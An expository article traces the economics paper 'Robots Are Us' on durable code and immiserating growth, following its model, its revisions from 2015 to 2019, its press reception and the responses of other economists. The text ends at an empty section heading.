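# "Robots Are Us" by Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs: its revisions and reception

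## The 2015 paper and the first reactions to it

The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation that circulates economists' drafts before journals review them, issued *Robots Are Us: Some Economics of Human Replacement* in February 2015. In the paper, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues simulate a small economy in which software improves, and find that later generations can end up poorer than they would have been without the improvement. Economists call this immiserating growth. The outcome is strange because nothing in the economy has become harder to make, but the improvement changes who earns the income and what they do with their savings.

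Seth Benzell was then a doctoral student at Boston University and now teaches at Chapman University. On his Stanford Digital Economy Lab page, *Seth Gordon Benzell*, he says that in a world of fully capable machines "the most important growth policy is national savings policy". Laurence Kotlikoff, his supervisor, helped develop the simulations economists use to trace the effects of taxes and public spending across generations, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences page *Laurence J. Kotlikoff*. Guillermo LaGarda, another of Kotlikoff's students, later held posts at Mexico's finance ministry and the Inter-American Development Bank, according to the CCJ Academy for Law. Jeffrey Sachs, of Columbia University's Earth Institute, also wrote about the subject for the general public, and conceded in *Smart machines and the future of jobs* that nobody yet understood it deeply.

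The two students met in a public finance class that had no other students. LaGarda recalls this in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on two contemporary topics through an intergenerational lens* (Lagarda Cuevas, 2017), which he wrote under his full surname and which includes the paper as a chapter. The two professors already had a model.

### The forerunner of 2012

In *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), Sachs and Kotlikoff asked whether the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, might at last be right. They used an overlapping generations model to answer. In the simplest such model, each person lives for two periods. People earn a wage when young, save part of it, live on the proceeds when old, and leave nothing to their children. A young generation and an old one are alive at any time, and the savings of today's young must fund all the equipment firms will have in the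 next period.

In the 2012 version, every young worker is unskilled. The young divide their savings between machines, which can do unskilled work, and their own training, both of which bring them income when they are old. Sachs and Kotlikoff then suppose that machines become ten times as productive overnight. The wage of the young drops from 5.10 units to 2.53, while the old, who own the machines and the skills, receive a windfall. The young now save less, so the next generation has fewer machines and skills to work with, and its wage settles at 2.03. Total output ends a quarter higher than before the invention, but every generation after those who were old at the time has a lower lifetime utility, a measure of wellbeing, which falls from 5.76 at the start to 4.58 in the long run.

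The result holds only if machines and unskilled workers are close substitutes. The ease of substitution between them must exceed the ease of substitution between their joint product and skilled labour, divided by skilled labour's share of income. Sachs and Kotlikoff guarantee this in their example by making machines and unskilled workers perfect substitutes. They also show that if the government takes some of the machines from the old at the moment of the windfall, keeps them, and pays the earnings to each new generation of young people, everyone gains, including the generation that gave up the machines.

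Benzell and colleagues kept the argument that low wages reduce saving, which leaves little capital, but changed the cause of the low wages. In their model, workers compete with code left behind by earlier programmers. Physical capital helps workers, and the more of it there is, the more a programmer's work is worth.

### The economy of the 2015 paper

"Robots Are Us" models two kinds of worker and two kinds of product. High-tech workers can write code or provide services, while low-tech workers, such as artists, priests and psychologists, can only provide services. Services require people but no machines. Goods require physical capital and code but no further labour, and the authors call this combination a robot. Code includes software and, more broadly, any rules or trained systems that direct capital, so a machine-learning system that improves under human supervision adds to the stock of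 code. The authors measure code by its usefulness, since a better program often has fewer lines.

One equation governs the stock of code:

A(t) = δA(t−1) + zH(t)

Here A(t) is the code available in period t, H(t) is the number of high-tech workers who write code, and z is how much code each of them produces. Each period is one generation, roughly thirty years. The code retention rate, δ, is the share of existing code that is still useful one generation later. When δ is zero, each generation writes its code from scratch, and the goods industry is a conventional one that runs on capital and living workers. When δ is 0.7, seven-tenths of the code survives into the next generation and about half into the one after that, so the production of goods depends partly on the labour of people who have died. The paper gives the example of Junior, a champion chess program of the time, whose old code had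 largely put new chess programmers out of business.

"Robots Are Us" models technological advance as a single permanent rise in δ. The authors suggest that an invention like the silicon chip might cause such a rise by making code cheaper to maintain.

A coder earns the rent that firms pay to use the new code now, plus the price of the right to use it later. If m is the rent on a unit of code and p is the price of a unit that survives, a coder earns z(m + δp). High-tech workers move freely between coding and services, so both jobs must pay the same.

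The price of surviving code also enters the rule for saving:

K(t+1) = φI(t) − p(t)δA(t)

The young save a share φ (their saving propensity) of their total resources I(t). They use part of these savings to buy the rights to all the code that will outlast the period, and only the rest becomes the next period's physical capital, K(t+1). Durable code therefore absorbs savings that would otherwise have gone into machines and buildings, an effect economists call crowding out.

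### The main simulation

The paper became known for a simulation in which δ jumps from 0 to 0.7 and stays there, and the young save a fifth of their resources (φ = 0.2). The simulation assumes that high-tech and low-tech workers are equally good at service work, so everyone earns the same wage. It also assumes that everyone foresees the whole future path from the moment of the jump.

The simulation in "Robots Are Us" begins with a boom, because coders who could previously sell only the current use of a program can now also sell the rights to its future use. Pay rises by 16 percent. High-tech workers leave services for coding, services become scarcer and more expensive, and national income rises by 13 percent. People who are young at the time end up 14 percent better off over their lives, while the old are barely affected. "Robots Are Us" measures these effects as the change in consumption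 under the old conditions that would make a person equally happy.

Then, as code accumulates, each further unit earns less, and firms eventually need new coders only to replace code that goes out of use. In the long run the stock of code is about 50 percent above its old level. By the code equation, replacing three-tenths of that stock every generation takes fewer than half as many coders as worked before the invention (0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45). The other coders return to services, which pushes the price of services down to 43 percent below its starting point. Wages fall with that price, and in the end all workers earn 44 percent less than they did before the invention.

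Capital falls even further, by 65 percent, and the published figures allow a rough breakdown of the loss. The young always save a fifth of what they have, so a 44 percent fall in wages cuts their saving from 100 units to 56. Only 35 of these go into physical capital, and the other 21, more than a third of the total, go into old code. This crowding out starts at once. Capital shrinks even during the boom, when pay and saving are both up, because the young spend the extra money on rights to code.

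The shortage of capital does not correct itself in this economy. Scarce capital earns a high return, but "Robots Are Us" assumes that people have logarithmic preferences, under which a higher return does not change the share they save.

So the economy ends up with plenty of code but little capital for it to run on. National income falls by 28 percent. People consume 28 percent fewer goods and 27 percent more services, and those born in the long run are 17 percent worse off than people were before the invention. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls from 75 to 57 percent, and the owners of old code collect much of the difference. Everyone still has work, and the misery that "Robots Are Us" describes comes from low pay.

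The full effect also takes a long time to arrive. The figures for capital and code are for the sixth period after the change, nearly two centuries later. No one in the model has a reason to prevent it, because each generation provides only for its own old age. Other economists later disputed this assumption.

### What the outcome depends on

With other parameters, the same rise in δ does less harm, or none. If the young save half their resources (φ = 0.5), long-run national income falls by 10 percent instead of 28. If they save 95 percent, income first rises by 52 percent, then falls during what the authors call an intervening depression, and finally settles 20 percent above its old level. Capital still shrinks by 35 percent, and the wage ends only 2 percent higher. Later generations consume more mainly because the interest rate is 74 percent higher, so their savings provide more income in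 old age.

How reassuring this result is depends on how one reads φ, which in the model is also the weight people give to old age when they plan their lives. Someone who cares equally about both halves of life has a φ of 0.5, and an economy of such people still ends up poorer. The 95 percent case shows that the harm is avoidable in principle, but no population saves that much of its income. The turning point lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.95, and "Robots Are Us" does not estimate where an actual country would fall. It uses round numbers for most of its parameters and does not fit them to data.

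*Robots: Curse or Blessing? A Basic Framework* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), a companion paper from that spring, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. It treated robots as capital that does the work of people, and found that better robots were more likely to hurt the young and later generations when the saving rate was low. It also found cases in which small advances did harm but large ones did good.

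The kind of progress matters as much as the saving. When Benzell and colleagues raise z, the productivity of people who write code, instead of δ, everyone gains. They explain that a higher z makes living coders more productive but not dead ones. "Better software" is therefore too loose a description of what causes harm in the model. The harm comes from code that lasts, whereas a tool that lets a programmer write twice as much benefits everyone.

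Both groups of workers lose in the main simulation because they are interchangeable in services, but other assumptions can leave one group better off. In a variant called "The First Will Be Last", service work needs both groups, as a clinic needs both doctors and nurses, and the young save 70 percent. High-tech pay jumps by 43 percent but ends 14 percent below where it began. Low-tech pay ends 17 percent higher because so many former coders have returned to work alongside low-tech workers. The outcome can be worse if tastes also change. If people come to prefer goods to services just as code becomes durable, national income falls by 48 percent in the long run and capital by 84 percent.

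"Robots Are Us" draws three firm predictions from this variety: a long-run decline in the labour share, technology booms that end in busts, and a growing dependence of current output on past software investment. The paper notes that the American labour share had fallen since about 2000. That decline is consistent with the model, but many other explanations for it already existed, and the paper contains no test that would distinguish among them.

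### The remedy and the warning

Because the first generation gains and the later ones lose, "Robots Are Us" proposes taxing the workers who profit from the boom and saving the proceeds. The fund would keep the capital stock from shrinking, and it could later pay a basic stipend to workers whose wages had fallen. The abstract calls for "highly tailored skill- and generation-specific redistribution policies". These would be demanding to carry out, because a government would have to recognise the boom, tax the right people while it lasted, and then leave the money invested for decades. Sachs and Kotlikoff had worked through a numerical example of such a scheme in 2012, but the 2015 paper includes the idea only in its conclusion, without a simulation.

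"Robots Are Us" warns against cruder measures. Restricting the supply of labour might raise wages for a while, but it could lower workers' total earnings and therefore their total saving. Compulsory open source would keep savings from going into code, because nobody would own it. But firms would then rely on the free code and hire fewer coders, so wages, saving and eventually capital would still fall. The warning about open source rests on a version of the model with different ownership rules, which the authors later reworked.

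### Headlines, and a question about paintings

The press covered the paper quickly. On 17 February 2015 HeraldNet ran a syndicated story, *Robots could make even high-tech workers worse off* (2015), and the Press Herald in Maine ran it with a new opening about humans becoming obsolete. The story was fair. It explained how old code can lower wages, reported the proposal for a tax, and kept the paper's qualifiers, "can" and "potentially". It did not mention that the result depends on how much people save. A day later Demo Memo published a blog post, *Technology May Immiserate Humanity* (2015), with the qualifier "may" in its headline.

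Quartz was less careful in *Study: We won't fare well in the robot-controlled future*. It reported that none of the paper's scenarios looked great for human workers, overlooking the one named "Felicitous Growth". It also reported that 68 percent of high-tech workers would have to move into services and would force lower-skilled people from their jobs. In the simulation behind that number, half of the high-tech workers work in services to begin with, no one loses a job, and lower-skilled workers end up with higher pay.

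The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, was more accurate on the main point: automation could bring misery or prosperity, and a high saving rate reduced the harm. But it wrongly presented the main simulation as the effect of adding a "positive tech shock" to another one, when both start from the same shock and differ in their other parameters. An investors' newsletter, Mauldin Economics' *Robots Are Us* (2015), raised the question of whether the Luddites had been right, but kept the condition that the decline would occur only without a serious policy intervention.

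None of these accounts reproduced the authors' qualification, "under the right conditions". The qualification did appear on the UCLA Faculty Association's blog, which reprinted the whole abstract. Benzell and colleagues are partly to blame. In the abstract, they ask whether putting people out of good work can also put the economy out of business, answer "Our model says yes", and only then add the qualification. The abstract never mentions the saving rate, so a reporter who read no further could not have known what the right conditions were.

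On 27 February, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, published *Is a line of code more like a factory or a painting?*, which quoted two of the wilder headlines, one of them "the robots are coming for your paycheck", and then examined the model itself. The World Economic Forum, which republished the piece, identified its author as Carter C. Price, a mathematician. Price granted that some code behaves as the paper supposes. For example, nobody has had to write Tetris again since 1984, except to move it to new machines. But he argued that paintings and films also last, and thousands of years of accumulated art have not put artists out of work. Similarly, programmers still produce new video games even though Tetris still works.

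Price's question is whether an old work does the job of a new one. That is different from how fast code wears out, which δ measures; art hardly wears out at all. The code equation assumes that old code does the job of new code, since it adds the two together as if a unit of either were the same thing. "Robots Are Us" tests how the outcome changes when it is easier or harder to substitute code for capital, or one type of worker for the other, but it always treats old code as a perfect substitute for new. If new programs are to old ones as new films are to old films, a growing stock of code need not drive down the pay of the people who add to it.

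## What changed in the versions of 2016 to 2019

"Robots Are Us" appeared in four more versions over the next four years. The headline loss of national income fell from 28 percent to 4.2 percent, although the simulated economy stayed the same.

Benzell and colleagues first revised "Robots Are Us" for the National Bureau in March 2016. The Inter-American Development Bank, where LaGarda then worked, issued a nearly identical version in April 2017. In October 2018 Benzell and colleagues rewrote much of the paper and renamed its two products, changing goods to corn and services to prayer. They added a formal proof in January 2019. Boston University's economics department lists that last version under a number from 2020.

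The table gives the long-run results of the main simulation, in which δ rises from 0 to 0.7 and the young save a fifth of their resources.

| Version | National income | Wages | Welfare | Blunt policies criticised in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | −28% | −44% | −17% | compulsory open source |
| March 2016 | −13% | −32% | −17% | compulsory open source |
| April 2017 | −13% | −32% | −17% | compulsory open source |
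| October 2018 | −4.2% | −24.8% | −16.5% | limits on intellectual property or labour supply |
| January 2019 | −4.2% | −24.8% | −16.5% | limits on intellectual property or labour supply |

The warning about labour supply was already in the body of the paper before it was added to the abstract. Nobody in the model values free time, so a cut in working hours has the same effect as a fall in productivity, and Benzell and colleagues conclude that raising the minimum wage would "backfire". They cannot test this conclusion directly in the model, because everyone in it has a job at the market wage. The later abstracts, like the first, do not mention the saving rate.

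### Why the loss of income shrank

The 2015 figures overstate workers' losses because they measure income and wages only by the quantity of goods they can buy. People in the model spend half their money on services, which end up 43.4 percent cheaper. In the main simulation, wages move in step with the price of services, so a worker who can buy 43.4 percent fewer goods can still buy as many services as before.

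The later versions correct for this with a price index, a measure of the overall cost of living. The index is q^κ, where q is the price of services in terms of goods and κ is the share of spending on services. Services end up at 0.566 of their old price and κ is one half, so the index falls to 0.566^0.5, or about 0.752. Income in terms of goods falls to 0.72 of its old level, and dividing that by 0.752 gives about 0.96, a real loss of roughly 4 percent. Wages in terms of goods fall to 0.566 of their old level, and the same division gives about 0.752, a real loss of 24.8 percent.

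The change came in two steps because the first index had the wrong weights. In March 2016, Benzell and colleagues weighted the index by the quantities people consume rather than what they spend, and their published figures imply a weight on services of about a third. They switched to spending shares in 2018 and added a note in 2019 that this is the correct index for the preferences they assume.

Another case is even more sensitive to the choice of index. In this case, people come to prefer goods to services just as code becomes durable. The long-run loss of income is 48 percent in the 2015 text, 4 percent in the 2016 text and 30.3 percent in the 2018 text, though capital falls by about 85 percent in all three. A change in tastes also changes the weights of the index, so no single index can be used to compare incomes before and after the change.

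The welfare figure hardly moved because "Robots Are Us" had always calculated it from what people consume. In the long run, people are 16.5 percent worse off with only 4.2 percent less income because more of their consumption comes in old age, when they value it less. Young people live on their wages and consume 24.8 percent less. Old people live on their savings and consume about 27 percent more because the interest rate is 110.2 percent higher. With a φ of 0.2, consumption in youth counts four times as much as consumption in old age, and 0.752^0.8 × 1.27^0.2 is about 0.835, a loss of 16.5 percent.

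The same reasoning lowers the amount of saving needed to avoid harm. The 2015 version reported a 10 percent loss of income for an economy whose young save half their resources. If one solves the model's long-run equations for the main simulation with a saving propensity (φ) of 0.5 and applies the later index, income ends about 6 percent higher and welfare about 1 percent higher. In a milder case tabulated by Benzell and colleagues, where δ rises only to 0.5, income gains 6 percent and welfare 3.6 percent. Welfare begins to rise rather than fall at a saving propensity just under 0.5, well below the range that the 2015 income figures suggest.

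### Who owns the code

The main simulation treats code like a machine that only one firm can use at a time. Most software can be copied at almost no cost, so from the start the authors also examined other arrangements. For this they needed a second model, in which the number of firms can change. A firm pays a fixed cost every period to stay in business, and in return it gets a fixed amount of free code. New firms enter until the free code is worth exactly what entry costs:

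free code × value of one more unit of code = entry cost

In the 2018 version, the free code is 0.25 and the entry cost is 0.055, so one more unit of code is always worth 0.22. Old code can accumulate without making new code less valuable, because the number of firms falls instead. Coders also gain the right to sell the future use of their work, so their pay can only rise. Benzell and colleagues acknowledge that private code cannot make this economy poorer unless something, such as an oligopoly, prevents firms from entering freely.

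"Robots Are Us" compares three cases, with δ rising from 0 to 0.25 and the young saving half their resources. If code is private and only one firm can use it at a time, everyone is 6.5 percent better off in the long run and the number of firms falls by 11.3 percent. If code is private but its owner can license it to every firm at once, the gain is 11.5 percent and the number of firms falls by 20.8 percent. People who are old when the change happens lose slightly in both of these cases, because services become more expensive.

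In the third case, code becomes free for everyone one period after someone writes it. Nothing happens at first, since coders have no future rights to sell. In the next period the free code attracts new firms, the number of firms more than doubles, and 30.3 percent of high-tech workers leave coding for services. The economy then swings between periods when firms hire many coders and periods when they rely on free code, and the swings gradually shrink. In the long run high-tech workers are 9.7 percent worse off and low-tech workers 8.0 percent better off.

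Benzell and colleagues warned in 2015 that compulsory open source could make long-run outcomes worse. In 2016 they estimated that it would lower long-run national income by 8 percent and high-tech wages by 25 percent. By 2018 the case against it was weaker because one group of workers gained, though they note that both groups would be worse off under other parameters. They also now count the larger number of firms as an advantage, at a time when governments worry about the power of a few technology companies.

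The 2018 abstract combines conclusions from two models. The finding that durable code can impoverish later generations comes from the main model, where the number of firms plays no role. The warning against weak intellectual property rights comes from the model with free entry, where private code cannot impoverish anyone. "Robots Are Us" does not show that strong rights would help in the main simulation, where buying old code is one of the two causes of the capital shortage.

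### A cycle removed and an appendix added

Until 2017 the paper also had a section in which firms could switch between a production method that relied mostly on capital and one that relied mostly on code. In the section's example, the young save 90 percent of their resources. By the fourth period enough code has accumulated for firms to adopt the code-heavy method, which raises wages and therefore saving. The extra capital then makes the capital-heavy method more profitable, firms switch back, and wages fall. The cycle repeats forever, and how well people do depends on when in the cycle they are born. Benzell and colleagues compared it to the "long waves" of boom and depression described by the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff, but noted that the evidence for such waves is limited. They dropped the section in 2018 and kept only a footnote about it.

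An appendix replaced it, answering the criticism that new code always competes with people in the main model. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had built models in which innovators choose what to invent, and can create new work for people as well as automate old work. In the appendix, each worker chooses between an ordinary job, writing code that replaces labour, and writing code that replaces capital. People are worse off in the long run if the labour-replacing code becomes more durable, even though the young save 80 percent of their income, and better off if the capital-replacing code does.

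This answers only part of the criticism. In the appendix, programmers choose which code to write, but the authors still decide which kind becomes durable, which determines the outcome. The appendix also leaves out the invention of new tasks for people, which offsets automation in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

### The proof of January 2019

The full model is too complicated to solve with pen and paper, so the early versions relied on simulation. In 2019 Benzell and colleagues added a version simple enough for a proof. It has one product, no services and a fixed number of workers, all of whom write code. Production needs capital and code in fixed proportions:

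Y = D × min[(1−α)A, αK]

Here Y is output, D is productivity, and α sets the proportions. The scarcer input earns all the income. As long as code is scarce, coders receive a wage and capital earns no return. Once there is more code than the capital can use, another unit of code adds nothing to output and the wage drops to zero. The young then have nothing to save, so the next period has no capital, and output is zero from then on.

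Code becomes abundant at date T, the first period in which

αφD < (1 − δ^(T+1)) / (1 − δ)

The left side is the amount of code that can be used with the available capital. The right side is the stock of code, measured in generations' worth of new code. More saving raises the left side, and more durable code raises the right side.

Suppose that α is 0.5, D is 4.4, φ is 0.9 and each generation writes one unit of code. The left side is then 1.98. If δ rises to 0.7, the stock of code is 1 in period 0, 1.7 in period 1 and 2.19 in period 2, when it exceeds 1.98. Output rises from 2.2 to 3.74 and then to 4.36, before falling to zero in period 3. The old people of period 2 do very well because capital has become the scarce input and they own all of it. If δ rises only to 0.2, the stock never exceeds 1.25 and output doesn't collapse.

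The condition is a shortcut, because it ignores the savings that people spend on old code before period T. Both examples still hold with this spending included. For values of δ between about 0.31 and 0.49, however, the condition wrongly implies that code stays scarce for ever, because buying old code would leave too little capital for that. Capital and code would at some point have to be exactly in balance, which Benzell and colleagues set aside as implausible.

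The economy in the example collapses even though its young save 90 percent of their income, so in this version a high saving rate may only delay the collapse. But the example makes the extreme assumptions that firms cannot substitute code for capital and that coders have no other work. In the full model coders can move into services, so their wage never reaches zero. At the opposite extreme, where code and capital are perfect substitutes, more durable code never lowers the wage. The proof shows that durable code can in principle lower wages and so leave an economy short of capital, but not how strong this effect would be in an actual economy.

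### The defence of the parameters

In the later versions, Benzell and colleagues also tried to justify some of their round parameter values. They wrote in 2019 that a saving propensity of 0.2 may look low but implies a return on capital of 1.66 over thirty years, or "1.02 percent on an annual basis". Since American capital earns far more than that, they argued, their model economy if anything has too much saving.

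The conversion to an annual rate looks wrong. A return of 1.66 turns one unit of savings into 2.66 units after thirty years, which is about 3.3 percent a year. The thirtieth root of 1.66 is roughly 1.02, so the authors may have confused the return with the growth factor. Their argument may still hold, since they were comparing the figure with estimates of the pre-tax return on capital, but the margin is much smaller than they thought.

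In 2016, Benzell and colleagues added a justification for the code retention rate, explaining that a δ of 0.7 corresponds to a company that replaces about 1 percent of its code every year. They conceded that nobody knows the actual rate for the whole economy. American tax rules give licensed software a useful life of three years and let firms write off custom software over fifteen years, while some programs for older nuclear reactors have run for more than fifty. Tax rules are a poor guide to how long software lasts, but if fifteen years were typical, little code would survive a generation and δ would be close to zero.

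Two other additions defend assumptions about how people behave. The 2016 version cites several studies, all co-authored by Kotlikoff, as evidence that parents do not care about their descendants' consumption as they do about their own. The 2019 version argues that more realistic preferences would make immiserating growth more likely. When interest rates rise, people with such preferences save a smaller share of their wages, because they can save less and still have the same income in old age. Capital would then fall further than in the simulations.

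### Related papers by the same authors

The authors also changed how they described the paper's relation to earlier work. In 2015 they wrote that their mechanism was "the same" as the one in Sachs and Kotlikoff's 2012 paper, and in 2019 that it "differs". The two statements are compatible, since the first is about what low wages lead to and the second is about what causes them.

The 2015 companion paper, "Robots: Curse or Blessing?", belongs with the earlier work. In it, Sachs and colleagues found three conditions that made harm more likely: the saving rate is low, people readily switch between products that robots can make and products that robots cannot, and workers depend heavily on traditional capital.

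*A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, a 2018 book chapter by Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, reduces the argument to a single industry. It describes a "paradox of robotic productivity", in which an invention that makes investment in robots more productive can, a generation later, reduce total output and even the robots' own output. The cause is again the low pay of the workers who compete with robots.

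Restrepo, one of the paper's critics, was the second reader of LaGarda's 2017 dissertation. In the 2018 version, which introduced the appendix on directed innovation, the authors thank him for his comments.

The model in "Robots Are Us" predicts rising interest rates, but actual rates had fallen since the mid-1980s. To explain the fall, Benzell and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, proposed in 2018 that digital technology had made some other input scarce, one that neither code nor ordinary workers could replace. Benzell and colleagues say that adding such an input to the "Robots Are Us" model would make interest rates fall and leave its other results intact, but they do not simulate it.

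## How economists cited and tested the result, 2015 to 2024

The best-known theorists of automation mostly built on work other than "Robots Are Us". RePEc, a database of economics research, counted 89 works citing the paper when it updated the paper's page on 5 March 2026. The true number is a little lower, because RePEc lists some works twice, and a few of the citations are self-citations. Many of the citing works are about quite different subjects, such as the gender pay gap in Estonia or industrial robots in China's "zombie firms".

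The standard reference is a different one, with more than a thousand citations in the same database. In it, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, set out the task model, in which production consists of many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Automation moves existing tasks from people to machines, while other inventions create new tasks that people do better. In the simplest version firms spend equal amounts on every task, so the labour share is simply the share of tasks that people do, and

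wage = share of tasks done by people × output per worker

Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines take over six of them. The labour share drops from 60 to 54 percent, and the wage falls too unless output per worker rises by more than 11 percent. New tasks have the opposite effect. In the full model, automation makes labour cheaper, which encourages inventors to create new tasks for workers, and in the long run wages rise and the labour share recovers.

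This article does not appear to cite "Robots Are Us". A shorter article from the same year, *Modeling Automation* (2018), cites only the 2012 paper by Sachs and Kotlikoff, in a list of works that treat automation as if it added to the supply of some input. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this approach has "unappealing implications" and that the task model is more realistic. They criticize the whole class of models and do not address the argument about saving. Benzell and colleagues responded to the task model in the appendix on directed innovation.

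Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, cite neither "Robots Are Us" nor the 2012 paper, although they ask much the same question. Their production function is

Y = F(K, H + M)

where K is capital, H is human labour and M is the labour of machines, which can replace people one for one. An extra machine adds its own product to output. It also lowers wages and raises the return on capital, and the workers' loss exactly equals the capital owners' gain. Korinek and Stiglitz then let capital grow. If it adjusts freely, it keeps pace with the combined labour of people and machines, and the wage may end up where it started, even as the labour share goes to zero.

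Korinek and Stiglitz describe inventions that leave everyone worse off, but through a different mechanism. When farming became more productive around 1900, food prices and farm incomes fell. Farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities, and they bought fewer manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too. The harm in this example comes from a failure of the credit market. In "Robots Are Us", markets work smoothly except that people cannot make contracts with unborn generations. Korinek and Stiglitz mention a similar limit when they explain that workers have no insurance against automation because few contracts can span several lifetimes.

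### Do people save for their heirs?

The main objection to "Robots Are Us" is that its result needs people who leave nothing to their children. Many economic models assume a dynastic household instead, a family that plans as if it would live for ever. Such a family chooses its consumption by the rule

growth of consumption = τ × (r − ρ)

Here r is the interest rate, ρ is the family's impatience, and τ measures how readily it postpones consumption. If capital becomes scarce, r rises above ρ. The family then saves more and adds to its capital until the shortage ends and r falls back to ρ. Benzell and colleagues concede in their 2019 version that immiserating growth "would not arise" with a household of this kind.

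The equations of "Robots Are Us" make it possible to work out how much depends on the point. In the long run, the price p of surviving code equals its future rents, discounted at the interest rate. A coder's pay, z(m + δp), then becomes:

w = z × m × (1 + r) / (1 + r − δ)

If the interest rate r is unchanged, firms use as much capital with each unit of code as before, and the rent on code, m, is also unchanged. The main simulation begins with an r of 1.66 per generation. Had r returned to that level after δ rose to 0.7, pay in terms of goods would have ended at 2.66/1.96, or 1.36 times its old level. Services would have become more expensive in the same proportion, leaving a real gain of about 16 percent. In the published simulation, however, r rises to 3.49, the rent on code falls by more than half, and workers lose 24.8 percent. Whether durable code helps or hurts workers in this example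 depends on whether someone supplies the capital needed to bring r back down.

Benzell and colleagues answer by citing Kotlikoff's studies of family altruism, most of which he wrote with Joseph Altonji and Fumio Hayashi. *Is the Extended Family Altruistically Linked?* (1992) used American survey data on parents and their grown-up children. In a true dynasty the family pools its resources, so which member earns the money should not affect anyone's consumption. In the data, it had a large effect. In *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers* (1997), the same three economists looked at parents who were already giving their children money. If such a parent gains a dollar of income and the child loses one, a fully altruistic parent would give the child an extra dollar, but they estimated that actual parents give less than 13 cents.

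This is good evidence against the pure dynasty, but much weaker evidence for the opposite assumption, that nobody leaves a bequest. In 1981 Kotlikoff and Lawrence Summers estimated that inheritances and gifts accounted for about four-fifths of American wealth. Franco Modigliani, who developed the theory that people save mainly for their own retirement, thought the share was nearer one-fifth, still well above zero. People who are not altruistic may also leave money because they do not know when they will die. Such accidental bequests would still soften the result, because whatever the old left unspent would become capital for the young.

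Capital can recover even if not every family is a dynasty. Hiroaki Sasaki's *Automation Technology, Economic Growth, and Income Distribution...* (2021) puts both kinds of household in one economy. In the standard theory of such economies, as long as the dynasties own some of the capital in the long run, the interest rate settles at their rate of impatience, ρ, because they save more whenever it is higher, until it falls back. By the calculation above, workers' pay could then rise even if workers saved only for their old age, because the rich families would own the capital that the workers had not provided.

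Even if this only shifts the problem from poverty to inequality, it refutes the claim that everyone ends up poorer. The studies by Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff do not answer this objection, because surveys of ordinary families provide little evidence about the small minority who own much of the wealth. To defend the result, Benzell and colleagues would need evidence that the rich also fail to save more when returns are high, and they offer none.

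### If the interest rate holds steady

Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning, of the London School of Economics, reached a more general conclusion in *Robot Arithmetic* (2019). They asked how new technology affects wages under few assumptions: firms compete, doubling every input doubles output, and labour is the only input the economy cannot produce more of. They also compared cases where the interest rate is the same before and after the change.

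Competition keeps the price of a product equal to its cost. A better technology makes production cheaper at the old wages and the old cost of capital, so one of the two must rise until cost and price are equal again. The cost of using a machine depends on the interest rate and the machine's price. Average wages therefore rise if the interest rate holds steady and investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have for decades. Some groups of workers can still lose, since the argument is about the average.

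"Robots Are Us" also assumes competition and constant returns in its main model, so the two papers differ on the interest rate. In the main simulation, the interest rate over a whole generation rises by 110.2 percent, equivalent to an increase from about 3.3 to 5.1 percent a year. A difference of less than two percentage points in the annual rate separates an economy in which workers lose a quarter of their pay from one in which they gain. Investment goods also become about a third more expensive relative to what people consume, because low wages make services cheap.

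The long fall in real interest rates since the mid-1980s supports Caselli and Manning's assumption, at least for the automation that has already happened. In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) expect that a tenfold or greater increase in the pace of automation could greatly reduce the labour share and raise the returns to capital. A lasting rise in those returns would violate the assumption on which Caselli and Manning's reassuring conclusion depends.

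### When capitalists do the saving

Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, gave the most careful early response to this line of work. They discuss the 2012 paper and "Robots: Curse or Blessing?" at length, but not "Robots Are Us", which Berg and Zanna first cited in a later paper with other co-authors. They call the earlier case for pessimism powerful but object that it assumes wage earners do all the saving, when most American wage earners "live check to check". In their own model, workers save nothing, and a dynastic class of capitalists owns everything and invests in robots and traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery.

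Better robots at first reduce wages if

σ₂ > σ₁ / θ

where σ₂ is the ease of substitution between robots and workers, σ₁ is the ease of substitution between traditional capital and the work that robots and people do together, and θ is traditional capital's share of income. This is the condition that Sachs and Kotlikoff found in 2012, with traditional capital in the place of skilled labour. With Berg and colleagues' values of 0.5 for σ₁ and 0.35 for θ, the threshold is about 1.4, and they consider values of σ₂ from 2.5 upwards.

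The process then runs opposite to the one in "Robots Are Us". Low wages mean high profits, which the capitalists invest. In one scenario, with σ₂ at 2.5, robots become three times as productive. Traditional capital shrinks by 4 percent in the first five years, as investors prefer robots, and does not pass its starting level until year fourteen. Wages stay below their old level until year twenty. In the long run, output is 71 percent higher and wages 24 percent higher. When Berg and colleagues instead hold traditional capital fixed, wages end 11 percent lower, so the recovery comes entirely from the extra traditional capital.

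Over the whole path, including the lean decades, workers in this scenario still lose the equivalent of about 1 percent of their initial consumption, while capitalists gain 23.7 percent. The labour share falls from 61 to 44 percent. In other scenarios wages take from twelve to more than fifty years to recover. Low-skilled workers fare far worse when robots replace only them. In the base case their wages end 26 to 56 percent lower, while skilled wages rise by 56 to 157 percent. Berg and colleagues therefore contradict the claim that society as a whole becomes poorer, but support the fear that a large group could lose permanently.

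Even when dynasties do the saving, all workers lose permanently in the extreme case where robots are perfect substitutes for people. Capitalists can then keep adding robots and traditional capital without running short of labour, so growth never stops. Under the dynastic rule for consumption, endless growth requires an interest rate that stays above ρ. The interest rate therefore never returns to the steady level that Caselli and Manning assume, and wages remain below their starting level while national income keeps rising.

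### Stagnation, ageing and a shrinking share

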